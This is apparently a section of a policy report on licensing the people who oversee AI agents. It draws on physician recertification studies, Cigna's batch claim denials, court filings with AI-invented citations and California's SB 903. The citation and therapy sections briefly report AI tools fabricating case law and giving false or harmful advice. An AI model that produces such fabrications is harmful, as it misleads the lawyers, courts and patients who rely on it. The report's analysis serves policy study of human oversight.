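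In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a licensing board controlled by active members of the occupation is exempt from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Practising dentists held six of the North Carolina board's eight seats. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. States can still appoint boards controlled by practitioners, but failing to supervise them risks a lawsuit.

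A board can draw on practitioners' knowledge without giving them control. It needs that knowledge, as defenders of practitioner-run boards argue, because an official who has never reviewed an agent's actions might write a test about paperwork, or punish an overseer for missing something that nobody could have seen. But in the UK, Allensworth says, at least half of the people who make decisions about doctors' regulation are not doctors, and they are paid and trained for the role. A similar body for overseers could ask practitioners for realistic exam cases and let trained outsiders set the pass mark.

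### Who would write the rules for overseers

A new occupation has no senior members, so the first board would have to come largely from other groups.

AI companies know a great deal about how their agents fail, and a licensing exam written without their records would probably be worse. But a company might want an easy exam because strict overseers slow its agent down, or an exam built around its own product because that would make customers less likely to switch.

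Training companies would profit from mandatory courses whether or not overseers caught more errors. If a law required 100,000 overseers to take a €500 course every year, the companies would share €50 million annually. They would earn less if candidates could study on their own and just take the exam.

Allensworth would reserve licences for work that nobody can reduce to a set of steps, and only where customers cannot judge quality or outsiders may be harmed. Tattooing can spread disease, but it would not need a licence under this test because a state can write rules for cleaning the needles and inspect the premises. Ringing a supplier on the old number whenever its bank details change can also be written as a rule, so it needs no licence either. Deciding whether a programming agent's plan could destroy a database takes more judgement, so that work would at least meet the condition that it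 cannot be reduced to steps.

### Whether to exempt the first overseers

A legislature that tests all overseers at once may create an immediate shortage, but if it exempts current overseers, the test will take years to have much effect. Suppose 10% of overseers leave each year, at random, and people who have passed the exam replace them. After five years, 59% of the workforce would still not have taken it. The examination that raised the detection rate by 1.5 percentage points among those who passed would have raised the overall rate by only about 0.6 points.

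A 15% pay increase would be worth €6,000 a year to an exempt clerk earning €40,000. Experience is the usual argument for an exemption, but few people have overseen AI agents for long, and the agents they learned on may no longer be in use.

A compromise would let current overseers skip the course but require them to pass the exam within perhaps two years, and let them keep working in the meantime. Those who already do the job well would lose little, and the legislature would find out how many cannot do it.

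### Signs that a bill mainly protects insiders

Writing in ProMarket, Hartley and Kleiner argue that people who want more licensing should have to prove the need for it. Some clauses suggest that a bill's sponsors have other priorities:

- Licence holders or course providers control the board, and the state has no duty to review its decisions.
- Candidates must complete a fixed number of training hours, even if they could pass the exam without them.
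- The board can raise the requirements without showing that the change would improve detection or reduce false alarms.
- The bill sets penalties for unlicensed work but says nothing about how the board will investigate missed errors or publish its decisions.
- "Oversight" is defined so broadly that a programmer would need a licence to approve an agent's changes to the programmer's own code.
- The state will not recognise an equivalent licence from elsewhere.
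- Current overseers are exempt for life, while newcomers need a long course.

The last of these is the hardest to defend, because if the course is essential for catching dangerous actions, the people who approve agents' actions today need it too.

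## Board certification and recertification of physicians

In 1990, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), the private board that certifies US specialists in adult medicine, stopped issuing lifetime certificates. Internists certified after that had to renew every ten years, but existing lifetime certificates remained valid. This exemption has let researchers compare similar doctors working under different rules. Researchers have also matched doctors' examination scores with records of what happened to their patients.

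Doctors who score well on exams probably give better care. The evidence that care improves when a board makes doctors renew their certificates comes from a different kind of research and is much weaker.

### How internists renew their certificates

US board certification began with eye doctors in 1916. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2024) now has 24 member boards, which certify nearly a million physicians. It argues that certificates should expire because doctors forget what they learned, medicine changes, and people are poor judges of what they no longer know. Few doctors renew unless they have to. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025) reports that when the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) first offered renewal, it was voluntary, and fewer than 10% of eligible physicians took it up.

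Internists now renew their board certification mainly by taking either a one-day exam every ten years or the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, a quarterly open-book test that ABIM introduced in 2022. Doctors who take the quarterly test answer up to 30 questions a quarter, get feedback after each one, and pass or fail at the end of five years (ABIM, 2025). It takes about four hours a year on average, according to Medical Economics' *New route to MOC is a hit with doctors* (2024). The August 2026 issue of ABIM's *News and Notes* reports that 85% of the doctors due for assessment this year chose the quarterly test.

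ABIM's *Meeting the Assessment Requirement* reports that 98% to 99% of the certificates due for assessment each year meet the requirement. In 2025, 94,672 were due and 940 did not meet it. In 820 of those cases, the doctor did not take the exam in the last year allowed. The other 120, about one in 800 of all certificates due, belonged to doctors who took the exam that year and failed.

About 90% of certificates met the requirement through the quarterly test. The success rate doesn't measure how hard that test is, because no doctor taking it had yet reached a pass-or-fail decision and they only had to keep answering questions. The ten-year exam was a little harder to get through. About 94% of doctors who took it in the year it was due passed, and the rest usually had another year to retake it before losing their certificates.

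An exam that 98% of candidates pass does very little to improve care by excluding people, as the earlier selection formula showed. If renewal improves care, it must be mainly because doctors learn from the test or because some weak doctors drop out without taking it.

### Examination scores and patient deaths

The best evidence on scores concerns hospitalists, who look after patients during a hospital stay. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,898 hospitalists who had recently finished training, covering 455,120 admissions of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The study compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients. It tested two possible predictors, the doctor's score in ABIM's initial certification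 exam and the rating supervisors gave the doctor at the end of training.

| Doctors compared | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom quarters by exam score | Deaths within 7 days | −8.0% | −13.0% to −3.1% |
| Top and bottom quarters by exam score | Readmissions within 7 days | −9.3% | −13.0% to −5.7% |
| Top and bottom quarters by exam score | Deaths within 30 days | −3.5% | −6.7% to −0.4% |
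| High and low supervisors' ratings | Deaths within 7 days | +2.7% | −5.2% to +10.6% |

The 95% interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so a relative difference of 8% is nearly 3 deaths per 1,000 admissions. Scores did not predict readmissions within 30 days or how long patients stayed.

Supervisors' ratings predicted none of the outcomes, even when the researchers used only the rating for medical knowledge. The supervisors had watched these doctors at work, yet a written exam better predicted whether their patients survived. The interval does not rule out the ratings having some value. Still, this result should worry an employer who would rather trust a manager's impression of an overseer than a test.

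A 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* looked at the quarterly test instead, covering more than 4,000 hospitalists who took it in 2022 or 2023 and more than 260,000 admissions. ABIM reports that doctors who scored in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer seven-day deaths per 1,000 admissions than those in the bottom quarter, a difference of about 8%. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.7, so the true difference could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

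Those admissions took place in the two years before the doctors started the test, so taking it can't have helped those patients. The study is evidence that a score reflects how good a doctor already is, but it cannot show that testing improved care.

The middle two quarters did almost as well as the top one, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter. All three comparisons use the same bottom quarter, so a run of bad luck among those doctors' patients could have produced all three gaps. If the pattern is real, the test can be used to identify weak doctors, which is all a licensing exam needs to do, but not to distinguish good doctors from excellent ones.

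If a board removed the bottom quarter of doctors, and their patients then did as well as everyone else's, deaths would fall by about 1 per 1,000 admissions overall, assuming each quarter of doctors had treated the same number of patients. But the remaining doctors would each have to treat a third more patients, which could easily cause more deaths than the removal prevented.

ABIM's actual pass mark is far from the 25th percentile. *Journal Club MOC Literature Review*, by Teirstein, Cohen and Kirtane, assessed ten earlier papers for a rival certifying board. Kirtane noticed that the research on scores compared doctors with very different scores and did not examine the pass mark. A licensing authority needs to know whether people just above the pass mark do better work than people just below it.

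### Mandrola's objections to the 2025 study

The cardiologist John Mandrola criticized the 2025 study in Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*. He first objects to the timing, asking why the researchers did not measure outcomes during or after the test. This only slightly weakens the claim that scores signal quality, because what doctors knew in 2023 is probably a fair guide to what they knew in 2021. The 2024 study also comes closer to testing prediction, since its doctors took their exam soon after training, at the start of the careers that the researchers followed.

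Mandrola also objects that the study included only doctors who had chosen the quarterly test, and left out many more doctors than it included. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) points out that the researchers compared doctors within the same hospital. This addresses the possibility that better hospitals hire higher scorers, but not the possibility that lower scorers within a hospital get sicker patients in ways the records don't show.

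Another objection is that researchers can analyse this kind of data in many reasonable ways. Mandrola cites a project that ran about 1,400 analyses of meat and mortality, most of which showed no effect, and offers to bet that other teams would find no effect in ABIM's data. Mandrola could be right, since the interval starts at 0.5. The 2024 study found almost the same percentage difference in deaths among other admissions, but several of the same researchers worked on both studies and may have made the same analytical choices.

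Mandrola also finds the result implausible. So many things affect whether a hospital patient dies within a week, including the specialists who treat the sickest, that he calls a difference of 0.4 percentage points "pure noise". *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of scores in the US medical licensing exams, attributes 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death to physicians and 12% to hospitals. The physicians' share is small, but large enough to make a difference of this size believable. The 2024 study also offers a response to his point about specialists. Its top quarter of scorers asked for 2.4% more specialist consultations than the bottom quarter, and part of a hospitalist's skill may be knowing when to call someone else, as it was for the midwives.

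Finally, three of the study's four authors worked for ABIM, and Mandrola complains that none of those three declared this as a conflict of interest. The fourth, Bruce Landon of Harvard, has received consulting fees from the board. ABIM has an obvious interest in showing that its tests matter, and Mandrola's complaint is fair. But Paul Teirstein, who runs the rival board and describes himself as opposed to compulsory renewal, believes that most of this research is honest. He objects to how the boards advertise the results.

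Research from outside ABIM supports the same conclusion. The University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada reviewed 44 studies covering more than a million physicians. According to ABIM's summary, doctors with higher exam scores consistently had better results, including lower patient mortality and fewer complaints to regulators. The council runs its own licensing exams, so it is not a neutral party.

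### Unnecessary tests and new treatments

A test might also favour people who intervene too much, such as a doctor who misses few cancers because they order every scan. Results from July 2026 suggest that ABIM's quarterly test does not simply reward such caution.

ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes research on 7,089 internists who see patients outside the hospital. The researchers counted how many of nearly 900,000 Medicare patients received any of 25 services that usually provide little or no benefit.

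| Service | Patients of bottom-quarter scorers | Patients of top-quarter scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 25 services | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| Unnecessary diagnostic or preventive tests | 10.4% | 8.7% |
| Unnecessary cancer screening | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Unnecessary imaging | 13.8% | 13.2% |

Much of the difference came from two tests, a thyroid hormone test in patients with an underactive thyroid and a prostate cancer test in men aged 75 or over. The difference is modest, and more than a quarter of the top scorers' patients still received something they probably didn't need. A rule or a warning in the ordering software might prevent more of this than replacing low-scoring doctors with high-scoring ones would.

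ABIM calculates that 80,000 fewer Medicare patients a year would receive such services if all internists ordered them at the top scorers' rate. That would happen only if the other doctors could reach the same standard, and nobody has shown that raising a doctor's score changes what the doctor orders. Jonathan Vandergrift, the lead author, says this still needs study.

High scorers may also adopt new evidence faster. In 2019, US guidelines began to encourage two classes of drugs for diabetes patients at high risk of heart or kidney disease. The October 2026 issue of ABIM's *News and Notes* reports that prescribing of one class rose over 30% more among patients of endocrinologists who scored in the top quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter, but that scores made no difference for the other class.

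*Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care*, a 2019 study of 1,301 internists, found that well-organised practices gave better care only where the doctor had scored well on the renewal exam. If this finding is right and also applies to people who oversee AI agents, a better review screen might do little for an overseer who can't interpret what is on it.

### Why certified people may do better anyway

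In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), Landon says that the exam measures "knowledge that directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". The 2024 study can't show that the knowledge itself improves outcomes, because doctors who know more may also be more careful, and that care might explain why fewer of their patients die.

An employer who only wants to pick good people can use a test score that predicts performance without knowing why it does. But a legislator who wants to make everyone take the test needs to know why, because raising scores won't improve performance if the scores predict it without affecting it.

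Suppose a firm has 100 clerks. Sixty are careful and catch 75% of frauds, and forty are careless and catch 60%, so the average is 69%. The firm offers a voluntary certificate that teaches nothing. All the careful clerks get it and none of the careless ones do. A researcher would find that certified clerks catch 15 percentage points more frauds, and might recommend making the certificate compulsory. If the firm did so and everyone passed, the average would still be 69%.

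Much of the evidence for recertification compares doctors who complied with the requirement with doctors who did not. In 2018, ABIM researchers published a study of 1,260 internists who had first certified in 1991 and cared for 85,931 Medicare patients. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* compared those who had kept up their certification 20 years later with those who had let it lapse. According to HealthDay's *Certification status tied to physician performance measures* (2018), the first group did better on standard measures of whether patients receive recommended care. But all of these doctors had faced the same requirement, so the study does not show what would have happened without it.

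The same doubt applies to evidence from disciplinary records. ABMS cites studies in seven specialties, from surgery to ophthalmology, in which doctors who maintained certification were less likely to face action by a state medical board. In one study of internists, those with higher exam scores were disciplined less often and for less serious offences. Recertification may make doctors behave better, but it seems at least as likely that doctors who keep up with their paperwork also tend to follow other rules. A doctor already in trouble with a medical board may also find it harder to stay certified.

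A study of doctors who open blocked heart arteries suggests that initial certification is more informative about patient outcomes than renewal. According to Teirstein and colleagues, patients were more likely to die in hospital or need emergency surgery if their doctor had never been certified. Patients whose doctor's certification had lapsed did no worse than patients of currently certified doctors. But doctors with lapsed certification performed only 5% of the procedures, so this comparison is very uncertain, especially for emergency surgery.

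People on both sides of the recertification debate confuse recertification with initial certification. Teirstein criticises the boards' marketing for this. Peri and Eisenberg, who are sceptical of the current system, say that 16 of 33 studies linked recertification to better outcomes, 14 found no link and three found worse outcomes, but that count appears to come from a 2002 review of initial certification.

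### Internists with lifetime certificates

The 1990 exemption allows a better test, because the year a doctor certified determined whether they had to renew. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared 956 internists who certified in 1991 and had to renew in 2001 with 974 who certified in 1989 and never had to renew. Like the midwifery study, it compared how much each group's results changed, in this case between 1999–2000 and 2002–2005. The main outcome was hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented.

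| Yearly figures | Had to renew: before | Had to renew: after | Exempt: before | Exempt: after | Effect after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable hospital stays per 1,000 patients | 37.9 | 61.8 | 37.0 | 61.4 | +0.1 (−1.7 to +1.9) |
| Healthcare cost per patient | $5,157 | $7,633 | $5,133 | $7,793 | −$167 (−$270.50 to −$63.50) |

Preventable hospital stays rose steeply in both groups, probably in large part because the patients were getting older, and the increases were almost identical. The largest reduction within the confidence interval is 1.7 stays per 1,000 patients, or about 3% of the later rate. This makes the null result more informative than most in the licensing literature, though it covers only one kind of harm. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), an interview about the study, describes the results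 as neither ruling out nor supporting an effect on quality.

Supporters have better evidence on costs, which grew by $167 less per patient per year, about 2.5% of the average, among patients whose doctors had to recertify. The savings came from imaging, laboratory tests and visits to specialists, which fits the later finding that high scorers order fewer unnecessary services. Teirstein suspects that the researchers searched many outcomes until they found a favourable one. David Cohen, who was neutral on recertification and reviewed the same paper, saw no clear flaw in the method. He noted that the saving held up in most of the researchers' checks but was unimpressed by its size.

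*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, also published in 2014, compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 who had lifetime ones. The researchers, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, had no connection with ABIM. The 105 internists worked at four hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs and cared for 68,213 patients. The study found no significant differences between the two groups on ten measures, such as whether patients had bowel cancer screening and whether their blood pressure was under control.

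This does not prove that recertification does nothing for quality, although Teirstein reads it that way. For example, the odds ratio for prescribing aspirin after a heart attack is 0.98, where 1 means no difference, but its interval runs from 0.58 to 1.68. The study could therefore have missed a considerable benefit or harm to these patients from the requirement. Doctors in the two groups had also certified about 15 years apart on average. The researchers adjusted for this, but with so few doctors it is hard to separate the effect of a lifetime certificate from that of being older.

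The veterans' hospitals also already tracked their doctors' performance on measures like these, which may have left renewal little to add.

Both studies concern versions of the programme built around one exam every ten years, which a doctor could cram for and then forget, rather than today's quarterly test. The newer format might work better because doctors answer questions often and see the answers explained. Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, surveyed 1,015 endocrinologists taking it. About 95% said they had learned something, and 53% said they had changed how they treated patients or planned to. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, 77% said feedback had prompted them to study further, compared with 60% of the highest-scoring quarter. These figures are doctors' own reports to the board that certifies them, and the researchers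 say they are not evidence of cause and effect.

There is almost no randomised evidence. The ten papers that Teirstein and colleagues reviewed included one randomised trial. Cohen called its results largely negative, and Kirtane suggested that problems in carrying out the programme might explain them.

### The cost of renewal and a rival board

ABIM's renewal fee for general internists rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014, according to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*. The same article cites estimates that renewal costs a general internist a total of $23,607 over ten years, with a wide interval of $5,380 to $66,383, and costs a heart rhythm specialist $52,196. These estimates predate the quarterly test, which probably takes less time.

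Even so, the requirement could pay for itself. At about $2,360 a year per internist, the saving of $167 per patient would cover the cost once a doctor had 15 Medicare patients. This calculation relies on a single study of an older version of the programme. Doctors also pay the fees and give up their evenings, while the public insurer keeps the savings.

In 2014, the American Board of Internal Medicine began to require some form of assessment every two years, as well as the exam every ten. Gilman, Miller and Goldstein (2017), in *Board Certification*, describe the response as an open revolt. Nearly 23,000 physicians signed a petition against the changes. In a 2016 survey cited by the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), only 14% of more than 4,500 physicians thought recertification was worth the time and effort. But in a 2018 poll of the public for ABMS, 95% of respondents said doctors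 should have to show that they are up to date.

Teirstein's organisation, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, renews certificates based on continuing education, without another exam. ABMS objects that a certificate for attending courses shows only participation. That objection is reasonable, given how poorly lectures have taught people to catch AI errors. But if an exam that almost everyone passes has no measurable effect on patients, the cheaper certificate may not be much worse.

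Hospitals decide which certificates to require. ABMS reports a 2018 survey of 850 people who check doctors' credentials for hospitals. About 71% said their hospital required certification, but only 40% said it required recertification, and more than 40% said it accepted certificates from other boards. A voluntary certificate for people who oversee AI agents could similarly become nearly compulsory if large employers or insurers insisted on it. Each employer or insurer could still drop the requirement or accept a rival's certificate, which they could not do with a licence.

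### Testing and retesting overseers

Physician certification provides good evidence that a written test can identify people who do worse work. But ABIM has developed its exams over decades, and they describe patients and ask what the doctor should do. A new exam for overseers would need testing before it deserved the same confidence. Before making one compulsory, a government could give it to several hundred people who already oversee agents and see whether their scores predict how many seeded faults they catch over the next six months. It should publish the results for people close to the proposed pass mark, as well as for the best and worst scorers.

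The case for retesting is harder to transfer to AI oversight. The medical evidence does not show that compulsory renewal prevents harm to patients. But much of what an internist knew in 1991 was still true in 2001, whereas AI agents change within months, so retesting overseers would correct more outdated knowledge. That pace of change also means a ten-year cycle would be too slow to help.

A board can also use frequent tests to spread news. When the Zika virus appeared, the US board for obstetricians used its regular assessment to send doctors information about it and check whether they had absorbed it. A board for overseers could do the same when criminals found a new way to fool AI agents that handle payments. But an employer could send its clerks the same warning and a short quiz the next morning without a licensing scheme.

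AI tools are a newer problem for open-book tests. Doctors taking ABIM's quarterly test may use them, along with anything else they would consult in practice except another person. ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026) says that doctors may not copy whole questions into an AI system. ABIM's president, McDonald (2026), reports in *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* that ABIM has temporarily suspended a small number of doctors from the test and cancelled the results of an even smaller number for breaking its rules on sharing questions.

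The scores in the studies of deaths and unnecessary services came from doctors who started the test in 2022 or 2023, when AI tools were far weaker. Scores predicted patients' survival then, but a score earned now may partly reflect which AI tool the doctor used. That would defeat the purpose of a licensing exam for overseers, because their job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. At least part of the exam would have to be supervised and taken without AI help.

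Mandrola thinks a randomised trial could settle whether ABIM's tests improve care, and blames the board's monopoly for the lack of one. Teirstein considers a proper trial impossible, since doctors would know which group they were in. A trial would be much easier to run on overseers of AI agents, because their employers can measure detection and false alarm rates directly. A licensing authority could retest a random half of its licence holders after one year and the rest in the third year. If the two groups performed equally well in the second year, the authority would have no good reason to retest everyone annually.

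## Licensed doctors and lawyers who already check automated work

Some doctors and lawyers already do a version of the overseer's job. Doctors employed by insurers sign off on claim denials that software proposed, and lawyers sign court filings written partly with chatbots. Their licences have demanding requirements, yet some have signed work they had not checked.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

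In the fall of 2021, a Maryland man with persistent bone pain had a $350 blood test, which confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims, had signed the denial letter. The same doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a US news organisation, and The Capitol Forum.

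Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor described denying 50 claims in ten seconds. Company records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

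One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim, so even the most knowledgeable doctor could not have properly reviewed them all in two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment of correctly coded claims, and that it denied nobody care because the reviews took place after treatment.

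Cigna had a financial reason to avoid conventional reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it before denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the automated system's list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A conventional review would have cost more than that, so the denials would have saved money only without one.

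Requiring a doctor's review had thus protected patients partly by making small claims too expensive to deny, whether or not the doctor's judgement added anything, and that protection disappeared once signing a denial took only a second. Some of the tests Cigna used to pay for were presumably unnecessary, so patients as a group lost less than the full $2.4 million. A US Senate committee report cited by the insurance broker NFP found that AI claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of post-acute care, the care patients need after leaving hospital.

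The Maryland patient, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, a requirement that nobody taking the test for the first time could meet. An outside doctor then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A single appeal proves little, but because both reviewers were doctors, it suggests that an overseer's independence can matter as much as their training. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few were likely to reach an outside reviewer.

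### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, the patients argue that section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna replies that its doctors did decide. It says they looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. It also says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

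Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, March 2025) found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claim for wrongful denial of benefits, because they had not identified terms in their insurance plans that entitled them to payment.

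The other three could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to run their plans in members' interests, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, Drozd objected to the idea that a process is acceptable as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He thought this conflicted with the plain language of the plan. At that stage, a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true.

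The case had not gone to trial by August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the plaintiffs were due to ask in October for permission to represent other patients. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027.

If the plaintiffs are right about section 1367.01(e), California had already reserved these decisions for doctors while Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches. ProPublica notes that many states had similar rules. Such a rule ensures that a doctor signs each denial, but a legislature that wants doctors to review each case carefully has to regulate their workload too. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months, compared with 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each.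 Manual review would add administrative cost to medicine, as the former Cigna executive who developed the system objected, and a legislature would have to decide whether the review was worth it.

Each letter carried a licensed doctor's name. The doctors had plenty of relevant knowledge, but according to their former colleagues, the process gave them no chance to use it.

### Invented citations in court filings

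Lawyers who file documents written with AI sometimes cite court cases that do not exist. Any lawyer can check for this by looking up the cases. Opposing lawyers and judges also look up citations, so an invented one is much more likely to be discovered than a wrongly denied $350 claim.

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the first big scandal would "inoculate" lawyers against submitting such material. By May 2025, Willison (2025) was reporting 116 cases, 20 of them from that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the web page *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the software vendor Vaquill (2026) give later counts. Vaquill reports that 1,492 of the cases in the latest total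 are from the United States.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Courts and tribunals have responded to false citations in different ways. In November 2025, a British immigration tribunal referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator over one invented case and four misrepresented ones. The same month, a Canadian tribunal found that an Act a lawyer had cited did not exist. The database lists no fine for either lawyer. One US state has changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

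Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite judges' orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and courses for practising lawyers. But the daily average stopped rising in 2026, even though lawyers were probably using AI more, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen. Possible reasons include sanctions, better AI models and automated reference checkers, one of which Charlotin sells. The average also depends on how quickly Charlotin finds and adds decisions. A better test of the new verification rule would compare cases in that state with cases in neighbouring states, before and after the rule took effect.

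The total includes people who represented themselves in court, so it overstates how often lawyers failed. The database records which kind of person used the AI, but the number of cases in each group would not show whether lawyers check more carefully. If each group accounted for half the cases but lawyers had filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents, lawyers would have failed a tenth as often. Nobody counts AI-assisted filings, so the actual failure rates are unknown.

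Courts can threaten a lawyer's licence as well as impose a fine, but a self-represented person has no career in law to lose. Conditions for that threat are about as favourable here as they could be for any licensed overseer, because the error is easy to prove, the other side has every reason to report it, and the judge knows who signed. Courts still dealt with about five new cases a day. The threat would presumably be weaker for a clerk who misses fraud that may never come to light.

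### Therapy and screening under a licensed professional

California's legislature tried in 2026 to reserve some mental health decisions for licensed people before AI took them over. The bill, SB 903, would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary support. Nonalgorithmic lists what an AI could not have done without a licensed professional's review and approval:

- make therapeutic decisions
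- communicate with patients as a therapist would
- produce assessments, diagnoses, recommendations or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- carry out screening or triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care

The bill made some exceptions. It would have let an AI score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a professional, but not use the score to judge how ill the person was. An AI could also have talked to patients on its own if the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised it for that purpose and it met privacy rules.

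The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). In June, Vermont's governor had vetoed a bill on AI in mental health services (VermontBiz, *Scott vetoes renewable energy bill H.710 and mental health literacy bill H.817*).

On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom signed SB 947. The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It requires human involvement but no licence, so a manager who approves a dismissal does not risk losing one.

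The case for SB 903 rested on users' safety as well as on having somebody to punish. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes concern about people relying on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight, and about chatbots whose advice had led to tragic outcomes. The same score on a depression questionnaire means different things for different patients, and a trained therapist can ask follow-up questions. In this setting, requiring a licence could add knowledge that the AI's user lacks.

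But some of the claims for clinicians go too far. Nonalgorithmic uses an example from Sharfstein, the former drug regulator, of a counselling agent that helps in moderation but may do harm at more than 12 hours a day. It argues that a clinician can tell the two apart and the software cannot. But software can count hours from a usage log. A clinician would help by noticing that a patient who uses the agent for only one hour a day is getting worse.

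TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools when there are already too few mental health workers. Some patients would wait longer for care if clinicians couldn't keep up with the reviews. To avoid those delays, clinics might rush the reviews, as Cigna did, and have one professional approve hundreds of AI triage results an hour. A bill that requires approval should therefore limit how many approvals one person may give.

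The sponsors also stood to gain. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists three, including the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, whose members would have kept the reserved work. They may still be right about the risks, but their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that a therapist's approval catches the AI's mistakes.

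### Successful checks that nobody counts

Newspapers and courts notice when licensed people fail, but a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public record, and neither does an insurance doctor who stops a wrong denial. These sources therefore can't give a detection rate for either group. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's warning that his database tracks court decisions, not the larger number of fake citations in filings.

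Indirect evidence suggests that lawyers catch many AI errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. If a lawyer relied on ten unchecked answers per filing, each with an independent 17% chance of being wrong, about 84% of the filings would contain at least one error. Courts receive an enormous number of filings, so if most lawyers worked this way, 2,184 decisions worldwide would be a surprisingly small total. However, newer tools may be more accurate, and judges could easily miss many of the errors because they would be subtler than a citation to a nonexistent case.

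In Cigna's case, even the number of wrong denials is unknown. The system's developer told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If it was almost always right, a doctor who spent five minutes on a claim would almost always have reached the same decision as one who spent a second. Independent doctors could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400.

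Unlike an AI agent, PxDx only compared codes with a fixed list. Cigna also saved money when a doctor let a wrong denial through, whereas the accounts clerk's employer loses €48,000 when the clerk lets a fraud through, so it has a reason to give the clerk time to check. The Cigna case is a better guide to agents whose mistakes profit the company that runs them, such as one that rejects refund requests.

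### Whether a licence for checking AI would do better

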